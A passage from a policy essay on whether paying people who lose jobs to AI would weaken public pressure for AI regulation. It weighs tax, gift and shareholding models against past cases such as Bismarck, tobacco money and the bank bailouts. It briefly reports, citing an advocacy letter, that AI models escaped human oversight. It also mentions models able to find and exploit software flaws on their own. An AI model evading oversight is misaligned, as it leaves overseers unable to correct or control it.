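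German workers kept their insurance but waited a long time for political power. Parliament gained control over the government only in 1918 and 1919, after Germany had lost the First World War and faced the threat of revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson treat this as a case where redistribution delayed democracy. Kersting's findings make it harder to believe that the insurance delayed democracy by weakening the socialists, whose movement kept growing. Other obstacles, such as the power of Prussian landowners, may explain the delay equally well.

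The insurance outlasted both Bismarck and the empire, so a settlement from above can last for generations. Larson (2023) describes it as a precedent for later welfare systems in Britain and the United States. But German industry needed more workers every year. Between 1882 and 1895, employment grew by 57% in metals and machinery and by 81% in chemicals. Any government that abolished the insurance would have angered a growing workforce backed by a strong party. People whose work AI had replaced would no longer be a workforce that industry needed, and they would have a party only if they built one.

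## Is anger over jobs what restrains AI developers?

Bismarck was trying to win over an existing workers' movement. No comparable movement of people who have lost their jobs to AI exists yet, so compensation can weaken the checks on developers only if fear of job losses already supports those checks, or soon will. Between 2025 and late 2026, governments, voters and unions restrained AI companies, or tried to, in six main ways. Jobs were the main motive for only one of these, union contracts, which do not bind frontier developers.

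| Check | Who pushed | Main reason | Would paying displaced workers have weakened the push? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order on government preview of models, June 2026 | Security officials | Models that can find and exploit software flaws | No |
| Request to hold back GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Two White House offices | The model's hacking ability | No |
| Local votes on data centres, November 2026 | Residents, often by petition | Electricity bills, water, pollution, local control | Probably a little |
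| State AI safety laws | State legislators and safety groups | Catastrophic accidents and misuse | Hardly, though unions helped to defend state laws |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals in Congress | Members of Congress, safety and consumer groups | Cyberattacks, loss of control, catastrophic risk | Not so far |
| Union contracts on automation and AI | Dockworkers, performers | Jobs and control over work | Perhaps, but dockworkers took a large raise and still insisted on limits |

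### Security officials

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order bars its use to create a licensing requirement. The order's grounds are cyber defence and national security, and it contains nothing about lost jobs.

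The administration had revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day in office. Mondaq, a legal commentary publisher, attributes the later change of course to models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own.

The request to OpenAI had the same cause. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy wanted GPT-5.6 to go only to a few government-approved partners. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Fortune (2026) noted that this was the second time in a month that a leading developer had held back its best model. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reports that the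 White House cleared the launch after technical tests and that OpenAI scheduled it for 9 July. That was two weeks after the request became public.

The loudest objections to the access limits came from the industry's allies. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who warned that limiting access to the best American models would undercut the president's own strategy, and a venture capitalist who called the delays "hugely bearish" for investors. Workers had no visible part on either side. Generous compensation for displaced workers would not have changed the government's reason to worry about hacking.

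But security officials did not get everything they might have wanted. The administration argued internally for weeks about how strict and how compulsory the scheme should be, which delayed the order. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days with each model, and this was cut to 30. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the lobbying firm BGR, calls the cut "a minor win for the tech industry". Fear of hacking was enough to produce a voluntary scheme, but a compulsory one might have needed many more people to demand it.

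### Residents

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures were in Ohio. Piqua and Granville banned data centres outright, while Defiance and Conneaut banned those using more than 25 megawatts. Some of the Illinois votes were only advisory.

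In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) reports that 77% of voters opposed data-centre development and that citizens, not officials, started more than half of the measures. Jamil Davis, who canvassed northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, heard about utility bills and data centres from almost everyone. Mahoney traces the campaign largely to Memphis, where Black-led groups fought pollution from an xAI site. In Texas, voters also resented tax breaks for data centres, which may cost up to $3.3 billion. An El Paso organiser told Ruddock (2026) that rural voters saw the same politicians closing schools for lack of money and "giving billions to data centers" (*Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

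Compensation for lost jobs would not clean the air in Memphis or lower anyone's electricity bill. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026), by the consultancy Carbon Direct, examined 46 data centres, worth more than $170 billion in all, that developers had cancelled, stalled or withdrawn. It found that developers usually offered neighbours local benefits late in the permit process, and that this approach was failing. Earlier offers might have done better, but the Swiss and Nevadan surveys about nuclear waste also found that money did little to win over people who feared a local hazard.

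Amodei thinks much of this hostility is displaced economic anxiety, and there is some evidence for his view. Only about 8% of people live near a data centre, but opposition has spread across the country, according to Fortune (2026), and it delayed or blocked at least 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of the year. Saunders, citing the writer Andy Masley, thinks the complaints about ruined towns and higher power bills are mostly weak when checked against the numbers. If people oppose data centres far from their homes and on weak factual grounds, economic anxiety may be part of the reason.

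That reason could be distrust of the companies or anger about electricity prices in general, rather than jobs. The votes also do not closely match the places where AI threatens the most jobs. According to a Brookings study that Saunders describes, the counties most exposed to AI at work are the most Democratic, but Piqua and Defiance are in strongly Republican parts of Ohio. Compensation might reduce some of the anger in these campaigns, but probably not enough to change the result of a vote that the industry lost by 77% to 23%.

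### State laws and the bills in Congress

California's 2025 safety disclosure law targets catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored in the state assembly. Legislators and AI safety groups did most of the work on both laws.

Unions took a larger part when Congress considered overriding state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have set aside state laws on AI development for three years. In return, the leading developers would have faced audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three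 Years* (2026) lists labour unions and consumer advocates among the draft's opponents. This is the best example so far of organised workers helping to protect safety rules, and unions with less to fear from automation might have put less effort into opposing the draft.

Obernolte and Trahan returned in July with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte said would protect Americans from "catastrophic risk" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Trahan has since revised it without him. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two newer proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

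- **FRONTIER** would have independent organisations check developers' models, but sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **MONITOR**, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require a developer to get approval before it released an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI** would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to others. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost at once, but most of the rest would take 18 months.

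The sponsors of SAFE AI, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline on 19 November that they call "sweeping" and "bipartisan" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy is its only Republican backer. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (2026) linked an earlier push for regulation, which Beyer led in September, to cyberattacks and national security.

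On the same day, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and 19 other organisations wrote to the Senate asking for binding safety standards. The letter, ARI (2026), cites AI models that escaped human oversight over the summer and several whistleblowers' accounts. It does not mention jobs, and no union signed it. One signatory, Economic Security Project Action, belongs to a movement that campaigns for a guaranteed income, so at least one group wants both the payments and the rules.

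AI bills are held up more by a lack of votes than by a lack of arguments. Eleven cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). AI companies cannot be relied on to supply the missing support. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. The draft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's published support for a power to block such releases.

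### Union contracts

Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went on strike in October 2024 over pay and automation. The strike ended after three days, when port employers agreed to raise wages by about 62% over six years. But the union still demanded limits on automation before it would settle the contract, and the version that members ratified in February 2025 kept a ban on fully automated terminals.

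Video-game performers struck for almost eleven months and in 2025 won a contract requiring studios to get consent before using AI to copy a performer. Like the dockworkers, they were still doing work that employers needed, so these contracts are poor evidence of how workers would behave once they had lost their jobs and were receiving compensation.

The contracts also don't bind AI developers. A port operator or a game studio may have to limit its use of automation, but neither contract gives workers any say over which models OpenAI trains or releases.

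### What people fear

Job fears are much more common in polls than in the arguments for safety bills. According to ZNetwork's report on the 2026 Bentley-Gallup research, nearly eight in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade. The research also found that 39% think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, while only 9% think it does more good than harm.

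Because this belief is so common, many people will both worry about jobs and want safety rules, even if the two views are unrelated. If 80% of people expect fewer jobs and 70% want compulsory tests of AI models, at least 50% must hold both views. To find out whether the views are linked, a pollster would have to compare support for tests between people who fear for their jobs and people who do not.

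Experiments on workers offer more direct evidence. In the study by Battiston and colleagues, a pessimistic statement about AI and automation made people more likely to want government intervention. But intervention might mean retraining, taxes or a ban, none of which involves testing models for dangerous abilities. In a poll reported in Transformer, the newsletter that Hashim edits, voters want the next president to support slowing AI down. This is also ambiguous, because people might want slower progress whether they fear losing their jobs or fear a catastrophe.

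Experts do not always separate job loss from catastrophic risk either. Saunders cites an assessment in which the MIT AI Risk Initiative asked 272 experts which AI dangers had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes even with good precautions. "Inequality and unemployment" was one of the five that met that threshold.

### Jobs lost so far

Hall points out that AI has barely affected jobs so far. Unemployment in the United States was 4.3% when Saunders wrote in June. According to a study that ZNetwork cites, American employers gave AI as the reason for 101,743 job cuts in the first half of 2026, about 23% of all the cuts they announced. Companies may give other reasons for cuts that AI caused, or blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

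Even if the employers' count is right, it is less than a thirtieth of the rise in unemployment that Hall expects to set off a backlash. That rise is two percentage points, or 3.4 million people in a labour force of about 170 million.

Research on young workers is less reassuring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), at Stanford, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement. The Banque de France (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada (2026) found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so some of the gap in France and the United States may have other causes.

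If AI first harms workers by reducing hiring, the people it hurts will be hard to organise. A graduate who never gets a first job has no colleagues to strike with and often cannot know that AI was the reason. Wage insurance and other schemes that pay only people who have lost a job would not placate them. Even so, they may be getting angrier. In the Bentley-Gallup research, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in a year.

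### Money against regulation

AI investors can already weaken these checks more cheaply by funding super PACs than by compensating people who lose their jobs. Super PACs are American campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Saunders describes hundred-million-dollar super PACs that the labs' investors set up to elect people who favour deregulation. The best known is Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act. A smaller rival network, Public First, supports candidates who want more regulation and has received $20 million from Anthropic. Irwin, writing for Transformer, expects the AI industry to spend far more on the 2028 election than it did on the midterms.

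Divided among all Americans, $100 million is about 30 cents each. The fund in Sanders's bill would pay out $350 billion a year, 3,500 times as much. A developer that cared only about avoiding rules would therefore spend money on elections rather than dividends. Companies that offer both may have other motives for the dividend, such as keeping their customers or avoiding a worse tax.

Election money and compensation could still reinforce each other. Advertising has the most effect on undecided voters, and legislators can more safely do a donor a favour when few people are paying attention. If generous payments made voters stop caring about AI, each dollar a super PAC spent would have more influence.

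### Bans or oversight

Most of the checks of 2025 and 2026 would have happened even if every displaced worker had received generous compensation. But the strongest of them are either temporary, like the delay to GPT-5.6, or not yet law. A president can issue an order with the support of a few officials, whereas a bill like MONITOR or SAFE AI needs a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. Fear of job loss is the largest source of support not yet used to pass these bills. In the invented campaign, an executive order might need only the 15 people who care about the danger, while a law that can block a model might also need the 20 workers.

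Those workers might prefer bans. In November, voters mostly chose to stop or restrict construction, but this may reflect the powers of towns more than what voters want, because a town can refuse a building permit but has no authority over how OpenAI tests its software.

The anger may also help decide who sits in Congress. Sherrod Brown made data centres a central part of his Senate campaign in Ohio, called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won. James Talarico, who wants to end the Texas tax exemption for data centres, also won a Senate seat. Neither necessarily won because of data centres. After similar results in November 2025, Fortune (2025) pointed out that no exit polls showed whether people had voted with the issue in mind. But whatever their voters' reasons, both will now vote on any bill about testing frontier models.

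The effect of compensation would depend largely on what a bill contains. Workers with little reason to campaign for safety tests would still have a direct interest in SAFE AI's limits on how fast capabilities may grow, because slower progress would let them keep their jobs longer. Compensation for job losses would therefore reduce support for the testing rules only slightly. It could reduce support for the limits on growth much more, especially if Congress took up the bill after large layoffs, when workers would be most likely to fight for the bill and the government would be under the most pressure to pay them.

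## Tax, gift or shares: how the source of the money affects regulators

Angry workers could help to pass a strict AI law, but officials might enforce it less firmly if their government made money from the companies. The strength of that temptation would depend on whether the money for compensation came from a tax on AI companies, shares in them or a gift. OpenAI's offer of 5% of its stock would be both a gift and a shareholding.

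### What a safety delay would cost a shareholder

Suppose a public fund owned the 5% of OpenAI that the company discussed giving away, and a regulator held back the next model for six months. If investors responded by cutting 10% from OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, shareholders would lose $85.2 billion, including about $4.3 billion for the public fund.

*The Shareholder's Brake*, from the newsletter scenarica, uses a similar example, though an arithmetic error halves the loss. It argues that the stake would matter even if nobody was corrupt. People who manage public money have a duty to protect it, so the fund's managers would be doing their job by telling the regulator what the delay had cost. A regulator could ignore them once, but over a hundred such decisions it might give way a little.

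Nat Purser, who advises on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, objects to the stake because she does not want the government to hesitate to enforce safety rules for fear of reducing the value of its own investment. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, suspects that Altman may see 5% as a bargain if it protects OpenAI from rules that slow it down, or encourages the government to ban competing Chinese models. In the Schneier on Security essay *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders worry that if the public owned part of Nvidia, the fund's managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor.

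Citizens would barely notice the $4.3 billion loss. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, the yearly payout would fall by $213 million, or about 63 cents per American. Most of the pressure to avoid the delay would therefore come from officials.

That changes if the public owns much more and a rule affects the whole industry. If a limit on how fast capabilities may grow cut the value of the $7 trillion fund in Sanders's bill by 10%, each American's $1,030 would shrink by about $103, which people would notice.

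The 10% is only an assumption. The government's hold on GPT-5.6 lasted about two weeks, and OpenAI's shares did not trade on an exchange, so there was no public market price in which to see a fall. A fund that owned half of every developer would have a reason to support some safety rules, because an accident at one company could lead to restrictions on all of them. But it would have less reason to prevent harms that did not affect share prices.

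### What the public would get from owning shares

Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that money is a fairly small part of the case for public shareholdings. They expect the stakes in Sanders's plan to earn only tens of billions of dollars a year in dividends. They value the votes and board seats more. Voters cannot elect OpenAI's board or decide whether its data centres run on gas or wind, but a public director could raise both questions from inside the company. A director would also see internal documents that a regulator might not know to ask for.

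A visible stake may also make people feel that the industry's wealth is partly theirs, and the experiments in Uganda suggest that this feeling makes people demand more of leaders. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) thinks a small public stake could help AI companies earn public trust. He also sees a danger, since giving up some equity may be cheaper for a company than facing strict regulation or a break-up.

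Wilkins and Tucker, who work at the progressive Roosevelt Institute, admit that a government could misuse its shareholder votes, for instance by pushing boards to enrich the president's family. Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, worries that government ownership would give politicians more influence over what AI models say (*Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI*).

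A 5% stake would give the government little influence over a company, while a 50% stake would give it a great deal but make the financial conflict ten times larger. However, a government can have control without a claim on profits. The US government holds a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets it veto certain decisions but gives it none of the company's earnings. Wilkins and Tucker report that within months of gaining partial control, the administration forced the company to reopen a plant in Granite City, Illinois. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government block a release without losing money. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, accordingly separates the question of which ownership mechanisms redistribute AI's gains from the question of which strengthen oversight.

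### A tax on AI use

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) describes a token tax, which is a charge on the use of AI models. If a customer's use of a model costs $1 and the rate is 10%, the AI company pays the government 10 cents. Countries where people use AI could collect the tax even if the developer is based elsewhere.

The company could misreport how many tokens it had processed, because only the company can see everything a model generates. Irwin and colleagues would have the cloud provider that runs the model check the count. If that failed, the provider would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort auditors would examine the model's internal workings. The tax would exempt AI services that one business sells to another, which would avoid taxing the same work twice, but a firm that replaced its clerks with a rented model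 might then pay no tax on it.

Suppose a company sells $40 billion of taxable AI use a year, so a 10% tax raises $4 billion. A safety delay that cut that year's sales by 5% would cost the Treasury $200 million, while the shares would lose $4.3 billion. These figures exaggerate the difference, because a share price reflects all future years and the tax loss covers only one. If sales stayed 5% lower permanently, the Treasury would lose $200 million every year, nearly as much as the $213 million the fund would lose in payouts.

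The tax would still give officials less reason to object to the delay, mainly because the government could recover the money in other ways:

| Event | 5% of the shares | 10% token tax | 21% tax on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delay cuts the company's value by 10% and the year's sales by 5% | Fund loses $4.3 billion on paper | Treasury loses $200 million | Treasury loses 21% of the lost profit |
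| Customers move to a rival | Fund loses, unless it also owns the rival | No change, because the rival pays the tax | Little change if the rival is as profitable |
| The company spends $1 billion more on safety tests | Fund's part of the lost profit is $50 million | No change | Treasury loses $210 million |
| The government wants the lost money back | It has to wait for the shares to recover | It can raise the rate | It can raise the rate |

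The federal government already taxes company profits at 21%. Once an AI developer makes a profit, this tax will give the government a larger share of its earnings than a 5% shareholding would. The government taxes drug makers and airlines in the same way and still regulates them. A shareholding adds a share price that can fall the day after a regulatory decision and a manager whose duty is to object.

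The size of the revenue may matter more than its form. Irwin and colleagues also worry that a government living on AI revenue would neglect its citizens, and they want governments to pass a token tax before that happens. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, models how productive AI would have to be to fund a universal payment that costs 11% of GDP. AI would have to make automated tasks about 5.6 times as productive as they are today if the government captured 15% of the income from AI, and about 3.2 times if it captured 33%. Raising the government's portion further, up to full nationalisation, would help less, especially if safety costs were high.

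This suggests that taxes could raise most of what is needed without public ownership. But 11% of GDP is about two-thirds of what the federal government now collects from all sources. A government that raised that much from a few AI companies would have a strong reason to protect them, even if it owned no shares.

### Gifts and binding promises

A donor can decide when to give, how much, and on what terms. OpenAI's conversations about a stake were still "very preliminary" when Axios reported them in July, and the company could have withdrawn the idea at any time. A gift can influence regulators before anyone has received it, because an official deciding whether to delay a model would know that a harsh decision might end the offer. Once a government has received an unconditional gift of cash, regulating the donor no longer puts that gift at risk, but a gift of shares loses value if the company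 does.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to remove most of that discretion. An AI company would sign a binding contract to donate part of its profits if they ever exceeded roughly 1% of the world's economic output. If the world produces $120 trillion a year, the threshold is $1.2 trillion, far more than any company has ever earned in a year. If the clause took 20% of profits above that level, a company that made $1.5 trillion would owe 20% of the extra $300 billion, or $60 billion.

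The company would sign a contract with a separate body that distributes the money and could enforce the contract. Companies might agree because a promise they will probably never have to keep costs them little now and may improve their relations with employees, customers and governments. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American law allows directors to sign because the expected cost is low.

Under such a clause, a company could not cancel the payment if a regulator delayed its model. But the amount would depend on profits, so anyone expecting to receive it would want the company to do well. O'Keefe and colleagues include protection from improper influence in their requirements for the body that distributes the money. The clause would also do nothing for people who lose their jobs while AI companies earn ordinary profits or none, and most workers who need help soon are in that position.

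### What the companies say they want

No developer has publicly made a payment conditional on lighter regulation. OpenAI says that a public stake would let Americans share in AI's gains, and Altman wrote in the Financial Times that citizens and their representatives "must make the rules". The day before news of the 5% offer broke, he proposed a US-led international forum to set AI standards. Axios's interpretation was that such a forum could let the government invest without regulating as heavily, but Altman had not made this a condition.

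Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has come closest to linking the two. Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026) summarises two points he made in a May interview. The first was that AI companies and the government depend on each other, because the companies need "light regs, contracts" and the government needs AI, so a new public-private hybrid might have to manage them. The second was that bad politics could crush the companies if they did not share their wealth, as Alaska shares its oil revenue. "People need to feel like they're gonna have a piece of this," he said.

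Lehane presented sharing as protection against angry voters and did not offer it to regulators in return for lighter rules. This is better evidence that dividends are meant to calm the public than of a secret bargain with officials, though the companies could still hope for both calmer voters and lighter rules.

Sebastian Mallaby offers another explanation in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, his Council on Foreign Relations podcast with Patterson. He argues that the offer is a signal to investors. If the government owns part of OpenAI, investors can expect it to give the company contracts and keep it in business, which would help when OpenAI lists its shares. On this account, OpenAI wants the government as a customer more than it wants a lenient regulator.

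Anthropic has refused to discuss equity, according to scenarica, and prefers to pay taxes. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress suggests that a company that prefers taxes may still lobby for weaker rules.

### Tobacco money and the states

The best-documented American case of governments depending on payments from a harmful industry began in November 1998, when 46 states settled with the largest cigarette makers. Public Health Law Center's *The Master Settlement Agreement* (2019) explains that the states gave up past and future claims for the cost of smoking-related illness, although individual smokers could still sue. In return, the companies promised yearly payments and accepted limits on marketing, including a ban on cartoon characters in advertisements. The payments last as long as the settling companies sell cigarettes in the United States, according to the National Association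 of Attorneys General's *The Master Settlement Agreement*. The states therefore had a financial reason to want people to keep smoking.

In 2003 an Illinois court ruled against Philip Morris in a case about "light" cigarettes. To appeal, the company had to post a bond guaranteeing that it could pay if it lost. It warned that the bond might prevent it from making a $2.6 billion settlement payment due to the states on 15 April. State attorneys general then filed a brief asking for a smaller bond, according to California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris’ Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision*. They said the bond was excessive and could threaten the states' "vital interests". They also told Philip Morris that they would sue if it missed the payment.

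The attorneys general were now helping a company that their states had sued five years earlier. California, Florida, Illinois, New York and Texas did not join them. Illinois legislators were considering a law to limit the bond. FMSbonds, a bond dealer, told investors in its commentary *Strange Bedfellows, Good Allies* to be encouraged by the interests the states shared with the tobacco companies.

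The states also protected the settling companies from competitors. Thirty states passed laws requiring cigarette makers outside the settlement to pay into escrow accounts meant to cover future damage awards, as Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Tobacco Case* (2006) reports. But the settlement also let the big companies pay a state less if they lost sales to outsiders and the state had no such law. Three small companies sued, arguing that the laws broke antitrust rules. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* warns that an AI company partly owned by the government could similarly use its connections to obtain regulations that keep new competitors out.

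Some states sold their future tobacco payments for cash. Illinois sold payments to the Railsplitter Tobacco Settlement Authority, which issued bonds backed by them (Railsplitter Tobacco Settlement Authority, 2017). Bondholders then had a stake in cigarette sales as well.

Yet American cigarette consumption fell by more than 50% between 1998 and 2019, and regular smoking among high-school students fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 6.0% in 2019. The attorneys general's association credits the settlement, which its members negotiated and enforce, but nobody knows how far smoking would have fallen without it. The states' dependence on the payments did not stop the decline, and it showed mainly when a court or a competitor threatened those payments. The states were also sharing only about $5 billion a year, so a government that raised a large part of its budget from AI might go much further to protect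 its income.

### Banks, carmakers and Intel

During the 2008–2009 financial crisis, the US government acquired about 92% of the insurer AIG, 60% of General Motors and parts of several large banks. Patterson and Mallaby note that Congress approved these interventions, and that the government had sold its last AIG shares by about 2012 and its last General Motors shares by about 2013. According to scenarica, officials made the bank stakes temporary and largely non-voting because they understood that a permanent government owner would be a compromised regulator.

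The newsletter argues that these cases say little about AI, because a bank's owner and its regulator both want it to stay healthy, while an AI regulator may have to reduce a company's value by holding back its product. This is only partly right, since the government has also tightened rules that cost money for companies it partly owned. Federal agencies completed stricter fuel-economy standards in April 2010, when the Treasury still owned most of General Motors. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad overhaul of bank regulation, that July, when the Treasury still held part of Citigroup. Public anger at the banks may have influenced Congress more than the value of the Treasury's shares did. If so, the Citigroup case is reassuring about public ownership only when voters remain angry.

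The government got its 2025 stake in Intel in return for $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won, according to Stan (2026). Stan's title, *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, quotes court documents that describe how the Commerce Department pressed for the stake. The documents come from a lawsuit that an Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, brought against the company's board and the department (TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026)). A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December.

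The government used its power over Intel to get shares, then used its influence to help the company. Mallaby cites a New York Times report that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called technology leaders including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook and urged them to consider Intel when they needed chips. Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400% by July, although other chip companies' shares had also risen. Its workforce had shrunk by about 15% since the government took its stake, so the government's gains as a shareholder did not come with more jobs.

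Nobody has shown that any safety agency treated Intel more gently, and such agencies have few chances to do so with a chipmaker. But the case shows that a government can promote a company within a year of buying a stake in it. If the government did the same for OpenAI, it would encourage other firms to depend on models that it might later have to restrict.

The Intel deal is one of about 30 such deals. In *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, Taylor-Kale (2026) welcomes the shareholders' lawsuit because she thinks Congress has failed to resist the administration's loose reading of the law. Patterson points out that several departments made the deals and that no single official is responsible for all of them. A government stake in an AI company acquired in the same way would have fewer limits than the bank rescues had.

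### Safeguards

Kalash offers the most complete list of safeguards for a public stake in AI. Each addresses a different problem, and some conflict with the reasons for owning shares.

Fixing the amount in law makes it harder to adjust payments as a reward or a threat. If a statute promised every adult $1,000 a year out of general revenue, a company could not reduce the payment after an unwelcome decision, and delaying a model would not shrink anyone's cheque. A donation of shares would offer less protection, since it would avoid the normal process by which Congress votes on spending, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026). However, Alaska's dividend shows that a legal formula does not guarantee the payment.

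Diversification reduces the fund's dependence on the companies that the government regulates. If the fund sold most of its $42.6 billion OpenAI stake and kept only 1% of its money in the company, a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost it about $43 million instead of $4.3 billion. A rule that affected the whole industry would be harder to diversify against. Zuckerman notes that seven technology companies with large AI investments make up roughly a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If the fund held that index and those seven fell by 10%, it would lose about $1.4 billion. Buying shares worldwide would reduce the exposure further.

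Non-voting shares address the fear that politicians will use ownership to interfere with a model's output or to help their friends. Kalash would cap or suspend the government's votes, and would either avoid board seats or give them to independent trustees. The financial conflict would remain, because non-voting shares lose as much value as voting shares when a regulator delays a product. The government would also give up the influence that Wilkins and Tucker want, who would prefer to keep the votes and have Congress oversee how officials use them. If the aim is public control over safety, a golden share or an ordinary law fits better than a large holding of voting or non-voting shares.

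Separating the fund's managers from safety regulators keeps people with a duty to maximise returns out of decisions about model releases. Kalash wants a ring-fenced fund outside any ministry that regulates or buys AI. *America Incorporated* (2025), from the foreign-policy think tank FPRI, also favours a dedicated fund, mainly so that professionals can manage the government's scattered stakes. Separation works less well higher up. The same Congress sets both budgets, and the same president appoints regulators and nominates the fund's commissioners, so a fund manager who could not lobby the safety agency could still complain to the White House.

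A ban on exchanging payments for lighter rules would address open bargains. Under Kalash's version, a public stake must bring no immunity from antitrust law, no waiver of liability, no preferential government contracts and no protection from safety regulation. The ban should also rule out blocking state laws in return for money, since states have acted where Congress has not. The wording matters because, in the tobacco settlement, the states gave up future claims of their own as part of the deal. The ban could not prevent an official from being lenient in the hope of a later gift, but disclosing meetings between the companies and the officials who negotiate with them would make that easier to detect.

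Enacting oversight powers before payments begin, or in the same law, guards against the risk that public pressure will fade once the money arrives. A regulator that already had staff, legal duties and the power to block a model would not need new public anger to create it. But if both are in one law, opponents of either part can try to defeat the whole, as American unions did with trade aid in 2015. AI companies that disliked safety testing could use the same tactic against a bill that combined tests with dividends, and legislators who wanted only the dividends could then pass them alone.

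Passing the oversight law first avoids that risk but gives up whatever extra votes the dividends would bring. It would ensure the regulator is created, but a later Congress could still cut its budget or leave its top posts empty.
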